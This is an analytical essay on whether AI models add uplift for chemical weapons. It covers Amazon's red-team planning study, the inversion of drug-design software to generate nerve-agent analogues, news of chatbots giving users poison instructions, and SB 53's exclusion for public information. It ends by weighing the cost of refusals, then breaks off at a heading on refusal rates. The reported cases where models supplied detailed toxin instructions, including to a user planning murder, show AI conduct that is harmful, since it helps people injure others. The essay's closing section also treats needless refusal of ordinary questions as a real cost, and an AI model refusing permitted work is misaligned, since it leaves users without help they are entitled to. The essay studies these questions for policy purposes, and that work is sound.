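A developer that tests biology first may also do little chemistry testing. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an unsigned commentary from osint4cbrne, says that OpenAI treats biological and chemical ability as one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for both. The commentary points out that the two kinds of weapon need different materials and supply chains, so a model could become more useful for chemical weapons without any change in its biology scores.

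### 527 people with a search engine or an AI model

The Amazon study seems to be the only large human trial that covers chemistry separately. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and 527 produced usable results. The study calls these participants "red teams", though they seem to have been individuals. The chemistry participants had taken at least one college-level course in the subject but had no degree in it.

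Each person wrote a plan for an attack. The organisers supplied the scenario, including the weapon, the target and, for chemistry, a budget of $7,500, and the participants had to work out the rest. In each domain there were three groups:

- One group, of 47 people in chemistry, wrote a plan in six hours with a search engine and no AI model.
- Another group, of 45, wrote a plan in six hours with the AI model.
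- The last group, also of 45, wrote a plan in six hours with the search engine, then came back for four hours to revise it with the AI model.

This design gives two measures of uplift. *Generative* uplift is the difference between plans that people wrote with the AI from the start and plans that people wrote without it. *Revisionist* uplift is the difference between the last group's plans before and after revision. The distinction is useful because a model might be poor at producing a plan but good at finding faults in one.

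Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. The organisers removed phrases that would have revealed this. They also hid the model's name and developer from the participants. At least two technical experts judged the science in each plan. At least two operational experts, who had studied terrorism or worked in fields such as policing, judged practical matters such as the chance of getting caught. When the graders disagreed widely, the organisers brought in another expert.

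The study counts uplift as material only if the same measure improves in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Each improvement must be statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and must be at least a tenth of the measure's range, which is one point on an 11-point scale.

| Domain | Plans made with AI | Share rated as showing expert-level instruction | Estimated chance that the plan would deliver the weapon | Threshold for that chance | Material uplift |
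|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The nuclear scenario was about stealing and smuggling material, so "delivery" means something different there. The estimated chances are averages, and for each domain the study used the lower of the technical and operational experts' figures. The study describes the 69% as a share of plans in one place and as a share of conversations in another.

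In chemistry, the graders found no technical uplift. The operational side of the plans improved when people revised them with AI, but the gain approached and did not reach the threshold for material uplift.

### Good teaching and no better plan

An AI model could teach at an expert's level in 69% of cases and still not improve the science in people's plans, because the 69% measures the quality of its help, not how much it added to what a search engine provides. If people can already find excellent explanations by searching, equally good ones from a model will not improve their plans much.

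The search engine may already have provided such good material that AI had little to add. Chemists have written textbooks and papers for well over a century, and a student with one college course can follow some of them. The study can't confirm this explanation directly, because the graders applied the expert-level scale only to plans made with AI and not to the pages that the search-engine group found. Nobody knows what share of those pages were also at an expert's level.

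Another possible explanation is that participants received good instruction but failed to use it, as seems to have happened in the biology tests where models working alone outscored novices who used them. Six hours may also have been too short for the AI to make a difference, or long enough for the search-engine group to produce similar plans even if the AI saved time.

The scenario gave both groups a weapon and a target, so it could not test whether an AI model would steer people towards an effective choice. Bostrom regards drawing attention to a promising option as a hazard in its own right, as do Lewis and colleagues.

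The description of the groups also suggests that people with the AI model may have used it instead of the search engine. If so, the study didn't test people using both, who might have done better than either group. In most of the biology trials, the AI group also had internet access.

Even so, this is the best evidence for the "already public" reply in chemistry. Among people with a little training, plans made with a chatbot of that generation were of about the same scientific quality as plans made with a search engine. The study covered only such people. It left out anyone with no chemistry at all, on the grounds that they could not act on the instructions, and anyone with a degree, on the grounds that they could manage without AI. The second exclusion is harder to defend, because people with doctorates gained from newer models in the biology planning trials, and a trained chemist might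 too.

### How much "no material uplift" rules out

An AI model can have a real effect and still get a result of "no material uplift", because the rule is strict. Suppose a model improves plans by 0.8 points when people write them from scratch and by two points when they revise them. Under the rule, this uplift is not material, but an attacker could draft a plan with a search engine, revise it with the AI, and gain the full two points.

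Chance makes the rule even harder to meet. If the true effect is exactly one point in both comparisons, random differences between participants will push each measured effect above one point about half the time. If the errors in the two comparisons are unrelated, both will reach the threshold only about a quarter of the time, and the requirement of statistical significance may lower that further. However, the study used many measures, and any one of them could have triggered a finding of material uplift, which made such a finding easier to reach.

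Both comparisons are required because the revisionist comparison can't separate the AI's contribution from that of extra time. People who revised their plans had four more hours and a chance to look at their work afresh, which would probably have helped them without any AI, and no group revised a plan with only the search engine. The operational gain in chemistry, the most worrying of the chemical results, could therefore be partly or even wholly due to the second session. The generative comparison does not have this problem, since everyone had six hours.

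No one returned for the second session without the AI, which limits what the study can show about the effect of revision. The near-threshold result is weak evidence of uplift by itself, but it is a reason to run that comparison. Amazon's recommendations give low-to-medium priority to finding out why the operational side of the chemical plans improved.

The thresholds in the table have a different weakness. They are based on real plots, and the larger the share that led to a weapon's use, the better a plan has to be before the study counts it as reliable. In the POICN database, 214 of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent led to its use, so the threshold for chemistry is 55%. Only three of 42 radiological plots got that far, so their threshold is 7%. The radiological plans passed with 23%, but would have fallen far short of the threshold for chemistry.

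The chemical plans did pass a threshold for mass casualties. Experts gave them an 11% chance of causing at least a hundred casualties, whereas about 3% of historical plots (11 of 387) had caused that many. But the organisers had told every participant to aim for a hundred casualties, while many real plotters presumably wanted to hurt fewer people. The 11% figure also covers only plans made with AI, so it doesn't show how much the AI helped.

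The graders seem to have been pessimistic about consequences as well. They gave chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that nearly every delivery would cause mass casualties. Historically, about one in twenty chemical attacks that went ahead caused a hundred casualties or more (11 of 214). The difference in aims explains some of this gap, but probably not all. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so there was no way to check the graders' estimates against real outcomes.

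Amazon had an interest in a reassuring result, because it was studying its own model before release. It had also helped to write the criteria, which closely follow the wording of its own safety policy. Blind grading and a rule that Amazon and Nemesys fixed in advance make deliberate bias harder, and the study did report an unwelcome result in the radiological domain. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and says a second round of tests found no measure above the thresholds. But a developer can also favour itself through its choice of rule, and a rule that required only one of the two comparisons would have been more likely to find uplift.

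OpenAI uses biological tests for both biology and chemistry, but in this study biology was the least worrying domain. The biological plans contained expert-level instruction less than a third as often as the chemical ones, and graders thought them less likely to work. A developer that had tested only biology would have missed the operational gain in chemistry. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since different experts graded each field and the biologists may have been harsher. Still, the results don't support the assumption that signs of danger will appear in biology first.

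### Explaining a known poison and designing a new one

A chatbot that explains a known poison draws on published chemistry. Other AI systems propose molecules that nobody has described before, and a developer can't argue that such a molecule was already public, even if the software and data used to produce it were.

The best-known example is a 2022 study by Urbina and colleagues. Drug developers use software that searches for promising molecules and penalises those it predicts to be toxic. Urbina and colleagues showed that the software could reward toxicity instead, and it generated more than 40,000 relatives of a nerve agent, according to *The Sarin shortcut* (2025), Jogalekar's opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

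To turn a predicted poison into a weapon, someone would still have to make the molecule, find out whether the prediction was right, and keep the product stable. Published experience helps with all of this for a known poison, but there is none for a new one. A group that wants to hurt people also has little need for a new poison, since the known ones are dangerous enough. New molecules matter more to a government that wants a weapon its enemies can't detect, or to someone trying to avoid the controls on known chemicals.

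Jogalekar argues that lone actors have usually chosen crude plant toxins because the plants are easy to get. He says there is no public record of an amateur trying to make a nerve agent, and he attributes this to controls on precursors rather than to a lack of chemical know-how. He thinks AI could weaken those controls because authorities work from fixed lists of named substances, and software can look for alternatives that are not on them. One new family of nerve agents was not added to the treaty's lists until 27 months after its first known use.

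If he is right, information and materials are less separate than the usual distinction suggests. Controls on a precursor are an obstacle only to someone who needs that precursor, and information about an alternative could remove the obstacle. In Lewis and colleagues' puzzle, access to materials would be the last missing piece, and even a little information about it could add a good deal of risk.

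Jogalekar also expects chatbots to make such software easier to use. Specialists have needed licences and programming skills to run it, but a chatbot connected to the same tools can take instructions in ordinary language. He adds that a person could assemble dangerous information from the answers to questions that each look harmless, much as Judge Warren feared somebody could do with published sources.

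His claims are more modest than the article's title. He says that AI makes such attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable", admits that some of the tools are at an early stage, and accepts that home laboratories may not become much more common. He cites no trial or criminal case in which anyone evaded the controls this way. The 2022 study shows that software can propose molecules, but not that a person with little training could make one from unregulated materials.

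There seems to be no direct reply to his article, but other work suggests some answers. In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) review the use of AI in chemistry and stress that much of an experiment is never written down. Results can depend on unrecorded conditions, such as seasonal changes in a laboratory, which chemists mention only in private. They add that people believe chemistry relies heavily on tacit knowledge, including the ability to anticipate problems.

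This qualifies Danzig's remark that a trained person making a chemical weapon can follow the recipe, because the process of making a compound may vary from place to place even though the pure compound does not. It also weakens Jogalekar's argument, because no one has worked out the unwritten details of an unusual route that software has just proposed. A chatbot might supply some of those details, as Amodei expects, but no published trial has tested this in a chemistry lab.

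The Amazon study only partly answers Jogalekar. It found no technical uplift from an AI model, but the scenario specified the weapon, and the study was not meant to test specialised design software. The result fits his view that know-how was never the main obstacle, but it does not show whether AI can get a person past the obstacle he thinks matters.

### The chemical weapons treaty body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It held a conference on AI with Morocco in October 2024 (OPCW, 2025) and then set up a working group of scientific advisers. One of the group's questions was what people can do now that was not possible before, according to slides from OPCW (2026). This is a better question than whether AI systems can discuss dangerous chemistry, because it compares what people can do with what they could do already.

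In their March 2026 report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence*, the advisers concluded that AI already speeds up the search for ways to make chemicals and the prediction of how toxic they are. They added that misuse of these tools, which include language models, could let less expert people design or modify toxic chemicals, and do it faster. They also warned that harm may come from users who know too little or trust the output too much.

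They paid particular attention to automated laboratories, where machines carry out the experiments and the user may be elsewhere. Such laboratories could reduce the need for tacit knowledge and change the signs by which inspectors recognise a weapons programme. For now they exist mostly in advanced research institutions, though companies have begun to sell the components.

These conclusions deserve some weight because the advisers drew on experts from several fields and avoided distant speculation. But the report's summary describes only what could happen, without estimating how likely it is or how much risk AI has added. It gives at least as much space to benefits as to risks, including AI's ability to spot inconsistencies in governments' declarations about their chemicals. The advisers recommend that the OPCW keep watching the field, since no assessment will stay current for long, and that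 it develop indicators of AI misuse to share with governments.

The commentary *Mind the Chemical Gap* says this OPCW report acknowledges that biological tests are a poor substitute for chemical ones. The report's executive summary does not mention the subject, and the commentary's footnote attributes the point to independent commentators. The criticism may be right, and the Amazon results give it some support, but this evidence does not show that the OPCW endorses it.

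osint4cbrne makes another point that is easier to accept. Existing chemical tests examine whether a model knows dangerous chemistry or refuses to discuss it. None examines whether a model can help an analyst find a hidden weapons programme in trade records and satellite images. If AI helps the people who look for such programmes, the marginal risk is smaller than tests of misuse suggest, and at present nobody has measured by how much.

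### People who asked about poisons

Trials measure what paid volunteers can do in an imagined attack. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on people who had asked ChatGPT about bioweapons and poisons on their own initiative. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) says the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.

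Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". According to The Decoder, OpenAI employees thought some of the instructions were simple enough for a high school biology student. OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because the model might help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. OpenAI banned the users but did not report them to the authorities. It told the Journal that it does alert the police when it judges a threat credible and real.

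The report is good evidence that some people with bad intentions ask chatbots such questions, which was open to doubt before. It is also evidence that safeguards sometimes failed outside a test. But, as with the transcripts in The New York Times, an accurate answer doesn't show what the person would have found elsewhere.

Suppose 300 people ask a chatbot how to make a poison. Most are novelists, students or morbidly curious, but ten mean harm. Eight of those ten would have found the same instructions in a book, and the other two would have given up. The chatbot adds risk by helping those two, but this is offset by any harm the company prevents by noticing the ten. The conversations may not show which of the ten would have given up without the chatbot.

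The "already public" reply is more plausible for poisons than for a pandemic virus. Poisoning one person takes much less knowledge than attacking a crowd, and the deadliest criminal poisoners in START's data mostly had little education. But ordinary murder is far more common than terrorism. If a chatbot even slightly increased the number of people who carry out a poisoning they have thought about, that increase could cause more deaths in a typical year than the chatbot's effect on chemical terrorism. Developers' CBRN tests would not detect this because they emphasize mass casualties.

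An OpenAI user asked how to make a toxin, received detailed instructions, and later announced an intention to kill their parents, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which cites the Wall Street Journal's sources. The conversation revealed the plan to OpenAI, whereas a library would have supplied a book without learning of it. OpenAI suspended the account but did not tell the authorities. The suspension cut off further help from OpenAI, but the user still has the instructions and can open an account elsewhere.

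According to Herald Business, the Journal also said that most other chatbots were similarly vulnerable. If so, a banned user could switch to another chatbot, so the risk seems to come less from OpenAI and more from the industry as a whole.

Pearl doubts that chatbots have given attackers much help so far. He mentions members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. He thinks a reputable book would probably have helped as much. That could well be true, but it is a guess that assumes the fighters would have thought to look for such a book and could have got one in a language they could read. According to the account he cites, they also practised a lot, and neither a book nor a chatbot could have replaced that practice.

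### The explosion in Las Vegas

On New Year's Day 2025, a vehicle exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a highly decorated US Army special forces soldier, had shot himself just before. Fortune (2025) reported that seven people suffered minor injuries and the hotel had almost no damage. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, thought that Livelsberger had probably planned something worse and that the vehicle's steel sides had absorbed much of the blast.

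The device was conventional, so this was not a chemical weapons case, but OpenAI's response was an unusually clear example of the "already public" reply. Police found that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT in the days before about explosives and where he could legally buy what he wanted. MPR News (2025) reports that McMahill called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. According to Police1, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned Livelsberger against harmful or illegal activities.

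McMahill said that Livelsberger had used the chatbot, and OpenAI said that the answers existed elsewhere. Both statements can be true, and neither McMahill nor OpenAI said what Livelsberger would have done without the chatbot. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Reportedly Referenced During Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Planning* describes the answers as reportedly general and available from other public sources. This supports OpenAI on the first of the three questions conflated in the phrase "already public".

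OpenAI's case is probably stronger than its statement. Livelsberger was a trained soldier, and a search engine could have answered some of his questions in a minute, such as whether a product was legal in a neighbouring state. He would very likely have found and understood the material by himself, and there is no sign that the chatbot taught him a skill he lacked. But this conclusion depends on who he was, because the same answers, though just as public, might have added much more for a frightened seventeen-year-old.

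So the case gives little support to the word "game-changer", and it can't show that the reply holds in general. The small amount of damage isn't evidence either way, because it seems to have been due to the vehicle, and a bigger explosion would not have made the chatbot's answers any less public.

Investigators could learn more from such cases than they have published so far. A person's search history might show weeks of failed attempts before a conversation with a chatbot and rapid progress after it, which would suggest that the chatbot made a difference. If the person had already read the same material, or the finished device didn't follow the chatbot's advice, that would suggest it made no difference. Neither pattern would be proof, since people also make progress by thinking and practising. Police in Las Vegas released slides of some of the man's questions, according to the AI Incident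 Database, but these don't show what he knew before he asked them.

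## How do laws and company rules treat information that is already public?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", and its definition of that term leaves out some public information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is the first law in the United States on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

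California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), treats a risk as catastrophic if a developer's model could foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model could do so by, for example, giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes risk from information a model gives a user if that information is also "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind chatbots).

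SB 53 does not forbid a chatbot from giving any particular answer, so its exclusion for public information mainly affects what developers have to disclose. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. If an attacker made sixty people ill by following a passage that a model had copied from a textbook, the developer could argue that the harm did not come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and that it had no duty to report the harm under that heading. Other laws would still apply, because SB 53 does not replace existing duties.

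### The baseline in the California clause

The clause rules out foundation models as sources, which sets what Alaga and Chen call a pre-AI baseline. A developer can't show that an answer was already public by pointing to a competitor's chatbot or an open-weight model. Small models are ruled out too, because the law's threshold for computing power applies only to "frontier" models, not to foundation models in general. This prevents each new model from looking harmless because a similar one already exists.

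However, the baseline is not tied to a year. A textbook published after the law took effect, in 2027 for example, will still count as a public source. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer counts once somebody pastes it into a web forum. A developer could argue that the forum is a source other than a foundation model, and its opponents could reply that the information still came from one. If the developer is right, the exclusion will cover more information as people post AI-written text, and the baseline will gradually stop being a pre-AI one.

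### Three cases

The simplest case is a model that repeats a textbook passage word for word. The exclusion almost certainly applies, because the form is identical and the source is not an AI model. Someone could still dispute whether the passage is "publicly accessible" if the book is out of print, costs $400, or exists only in German. The clause does not specify how easy access has to be. A translation is arguably in a substantially similar form, though it may be the only form the reader can use.

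Suppose a chatbot combines forty scattered papers into one clear account. If "information" means the individual facts, the exclusion applies, because each fact is already in a paper. If it means the whole answer, including the selection and order of the facts, no public source contains it and the exclusion does not apply. The second reading seems better. If the legislators had cared only about whether the facts were public, they would not have needed the words "in a substantially similar form". They also wrote "a source", which suggests that one source should contain the information, although lawyers often read a singular noun as covering the plural. The second reading is close to the government's argument about compilation in the Progressive case.

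Under the second reading, a court would still have to decide how similar is similar enough. Suppose a published review article covers 36 of the 40 papers, which by a simple count is a 90% overlap with the chatbot's account. If the other four papers explain the step at which most people fail, a reader could do far more with the chatbot's account than with the review. A court would probably find the two similar if it compared their text, but might not if it compared what readers could do with them.

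In the third case, a user describes a failed attempt and the chatbot works out what went wrong. The exclusion seems weakest here because no public source contains advice about this person's mistake. A developer could reply that a troubleshooting manual lists two hundred faults with their remedies, and that the chatbot only picked the right entry. That argument is plausible if the manual has the entry and the user's description matches it, but much less so if the chatbot had to ask five questions to find out that the user had described the wrong symptom.

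The law defines the danger as "assistance" but excludes only "information". Someone could therefore argue that when a chatbot diagnoses a user's mistake, or tells them which of three problems to fix first, it gives assistance that goes beyond information, so the exclusion doesn't apply. Others could respond that a chatbot produces only text, and all text is information. The exclusion could then cover most of what a chatbot tutor does, as long as something similar has already been published.

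Real conversations would mix these cases. A user might get a copied passage, then a synthesis, then a correction, and the passage and the correction might each be useless to him without the other. The clause excludes the risk from the public part, but it has no rule for dividing up a risk that arises only from the combination.

A developer also has to assess a model before anyone has used it, when it can't know what the model will tell each user, so it tests what the model is able to do. The exclusion applies to particular pieces of information, so a developer could hardly use it to exempt a whole model unless it could show that everything dangerous the model might output was already public.

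### Who could settle the meaning

No court or agency seems to have ruled on these readings. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing that September, lists the exclusion among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. It describes the exclusion as covering information in "substantially the same form" as a public source, which sounds slightly narrower than "substantially similar", though the difference was probably unintended.

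The same analysis gives some indirect support for reading the exclusion narrowly. The committee cited the MIT classroom exercise, in which chatbots helped students without scientific training, as an example of biological risk. Much of that help was gathering and explaining material that scientists had already published. If the exclusion covered all such help, the committee's example would largely fall outside the law. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally to further its purposes, which a court could take as a reason to read the exclusion narrowly. But opponents had negotiated for the exclusion, and a court may not want to limit it to word-for-word copies.

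The question may not come before a court for a long time. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. A developer also isn't liable for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer is therefore fairly safe if it describes its risks using a lenient but defensible reading of the exclusion. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend yearly updates only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

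A lawsuit by an employee might also lead a court to consider the exclusion for public information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing serious safety risks if they report a danger from a catastrophic risk, and that part of the law repeats the exclusion. If an employee warned the Attorney General that a model was too good at correcting users' mistakes and the company dismissed her, she could sue, and the company could answer that the information was public. But she would need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the definition, so the court might decide in her favour without interpreting the exclusion.

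### The vetoed bill and the laws that followed

An earlier, stricter bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill, which Newsom vetoed, had its own exclusion for harms from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the models it covered.

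The two clauses are similar but would treat some information differently. If a chatbot copied word for word a passage from a specialist journal that few people outside the field could find, SB 53 would probably exclude the risk, because the passage is public in identical form. SB 1047 might not have excluded it, because an ordinary person could not reasonably have obtained the passage. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My takes on SB 1047* made this point against people who said that the bill exempted everything public. He was right about the text, but "ordinary person" would also have been hard to apply, because a theatre student could not find the same things with the same effort as Relman, the Stanford microbiologist.

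SB 1047 put more weight than SB 53 on who could find the information, but it was more lenient about counting other AI models as public sources. Until 2027 it would have covered mainly models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train, and it excluded only these models and versions derived from them as public sources. A developer could have argued that an answer was public because a free model that cost $20 million to train would give it to anyone, an argument that SB 53 rules out.

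New York and Illinois have since copied California's clause. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the state's original definition of harm with California's "catastrophic risk". The exclusion in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's wording. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

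Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same exclusion, and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, confirms that the exceptions in the three laws match.

New York and Illinois use the same wording but have better ways of working out what it means. New York authorises an office in its Department of Financial Services to issue rules for carrying out the act, and that office could presumably define "substantially similar". From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, who will see unredacted documents and report on whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor could therefore find out that a developer had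 left a risk out of its assessment because it considered the information public, which outsiders can't easily discover from a published summary. An auditor's opinion would not bind a court, but developers might follow it for lack of better guidance.

### Rules without an exclusion

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has no separate exclusion for public information. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, among others. They have to consider whether a model would significantly lower the barriers for people who want to cause harm, or significantly increase the harm they could do.

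A copied textbook passage would seldom lower those barriers much. A synthesis of sources might, and a patient dialogue is more likely to. So the code could well lead to the same conclusions as a narrow reading of SB 53, but the developer would have to assess the risk to reach them, whereas under SB 53 it could exclude the risk at the outset. The code is more lenient in another respect, because it allows a developer to compare a model with existing AI and do less work if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

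Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), explaining how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction is a crime only if the person explaining intends a violent federal crime to follow or knows that the recipient is planning one. The statute, which came out of the 1990s debate about bomb-making manuals, carries a maximum sentence of twenty years.

This offence can apply whether or not the information was public. A librarian who photocopies a page for a man she knows is planning a bombing could be guilty, even though the book is on an open shelf. A scientist who publishes something entirely new is not guilty if he doesn't want anyone to misuse it. The same test would apply to the copied passage, the synthesis and the dialogue, because guilt depends on what the person providing them knows or intends.

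That makes the statute a poor fit for chatbots. A company that answers millions of questions a day usually doesn't intend any particular crime or know that a particular user is planning one. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if a user announced a plan, an employee read the conversation, and the company went on helping. Courts don't seem to have decided whether an automated filter's warning counts as knowledge if nobody at the company has read it. A rule about intent also can't help anyone decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because before release there are no users whose plans anyone could know.

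### The wording of company rules

Under California's law, large developers define their own thresholds for dangerous abilities in the frameworks they publish. The Assembly committee said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. But a large developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty, so the wording has some legal force. A framework with vague or very high thresholds is harder to break. Developers may change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

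In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI chooses which kinds of danger to track partly by whether they are "net new". A danger is net new if people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, without advanced AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. OpenAI also uses 2021 as the baseline in its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. This baseline is stricter than California's in one way, because a textbook published in 2024 would not count as already available.

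Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. That condition is very demanding, because a model would not meet it if another model, or a slow and expensive method without AI, could enable the same attack. A lower level covered models that gave significant help without enabling a whole attack. Meta has since revised its rules, so the phrase is more useful as an example of strict wording than as a guide to what Meta does now.

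Amazon's threshold refers to material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The word "tools" could include open-weight models, which would make this a post-AI baseline. In its 2026 study, though, Amazon compared using its model with using a search engine and no AI model, which is closer to a pre-AI baseline. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (2025) more explicitly provides for considering how much a model adds to the tools and information currently available, including open-weight models.

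Anthropic divides chemical and biological dangers into two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns the help a model could give more capable groups with novel weapons, which could do much more damage. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of CB-1. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

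Those two findings are compatible, since a model can save an expert team work without enabling it to create something new. They also show how much depends on the level chosen. The argument that the information was already public applies mainly to CB-1, because there is a large published literature on known weapons. No complete public account can exist for a weapon that nobody has made, although many of the pieces may be in print.

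### One model under several tests

Suppose a hundred people with science degrees each try to write a workable plan for a difficult but harmless laboratory project that stands in for a dangerous one. Five succeed with the tools of 2021, six with today's books and websites but no AI, eighteen with the best open-weight model, and twenty with a company's new model.

| Test | Compared with | Additional successes | Likely result for the new model |
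|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "High" threshold | Tools of 2021 | 15 | Probably crosses it |
| Amazon's "material uplift", measured as in its 2026 study | A search engine without AI | 14 | Could well cross it |
| Amazon's "material uplift", if "tools" include open-weight models | The best open-weight model | 2 | Probably doesn't cross it |
| Microsoft's comparison with available tools | The best open-weight model | 2 | Adds little |
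| Meta's former "uniquely enable" | Any other way to succeed | Not a matter of numbers | Doesn't cross it, since 18 people succeed without the model |

All the results come from the same model and the same hundred people. The companies' thresholds describe size with words such as "meaningful" or "material" but give no numbers, so even the likely results in the table are judgements. A company could also change the outcome by testing different people. If half the participants had doctorates and most of them succeeded without AI, there would be fewer additional successes in every row.

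California's exclusion depends on what the model wrote as well as on how many people succeeded, so it can't be added to the table as another row. If the 14 additional people did better because the model had found an obscure manual and copied it out for them, the developer could argue that the law does not count the risk. That argument would be much weaker if the model had helped by correcting their drafts, even with the same number of additional successes.

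## What is lost when a chatbot declines to explain?

The companies' thresholds and California's definition of catastrophic risk cover only the harm that a model might add. They leave out the loss to a student who gives up on an assignment because a chatbot refused to help. The counterfactual test applies to that loss too. A refusal deprives honest users and attackers alike of the difference between the chatbot's explanation and the next best one they would have found.

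If the material is easy to find elsewhere, a refusal prevents little harm and withholds little benefit. If the chatbot explains it much better than any other source, both the benefit and the risk of answering rise. A developer therefore can't easily claim both that its chatbot teaches far better than any textbook and that its answers add no risk because the facts were already public.

A student benefits from an explanation as soon as she understands it, whereas an attacker also needs materials, practice and luck to do harm. But the harm from the worst attack far outweighs the benefit of one good explanation.

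Suppose that 10,000 people a year ask a certain question and one of them intends harm. A chatbot slightly better than a search engine gives each honest person 0.1 units of benefit and raises the attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. A much better chatbot gives each honest person 1 unit and raises the attacker's chance by 1 percentage point. A household poisoning counts as 10,000 units of harm and an epidemic as 10 million.

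| Who asks | What the chatbot adds | Worst use | Benefit | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A little | Household poisoning | 1,000 | 10 |
| The public | A lot | Household poisoning | 10,000 | 100 |
| The public | A little | Epidemic | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The public | A lot | Epidemic | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Verified professionals | A lot | Epidemic | 20,000 | 5,000 |

A better explanation multiplies both the benefit and the harm by ten, so it doesn't change which is larger. That depends on how severe the worst use is and who is asking. The last row assumes 1,000 professionals who gain 20 units each because they can use the answer at work. Their training also makes a malicious one more dangerous, so the chatbot adds five percentage points to that person's chance of success, but only one in 100,000 intends harm. If the checks failed and the share rose to one in 10,000,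 as among the public, the expected harm would be 50,000 units, more than the 20,000 units of benefit, and answering would be a mistake.

### The people who ask

Nearly everyone who asks about a dangerous substance has an ordinary reason. A chemistry student needs to know why a reaction can run out of control, and the laboratory's safety officer needs to know in more detail. Someone about to mix two cleaning products mainly needs to know that it isn't safe. A firefighter outside a burning warehouse and a doctor whose patient has swallowed something toxic need answers within minutes. Arms-control inspectors have to recognise a disguised weapons plant, and journalists have to judge whether a government's account of a chemical attack is plausible.

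How much people lose when a chatbot refuses depends on where else they can get an answer. A doctor in a large hospital can phone a toxicologist, but a nurse in a remote clinic may have nobody to ask. People with few colleagues and poor libraries probably lose the most, for the same reason that a chatbot adds the most information for beginners.

Some useful research shares many of its steps with dangerous work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Another example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

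### How often models refuse ordinary work

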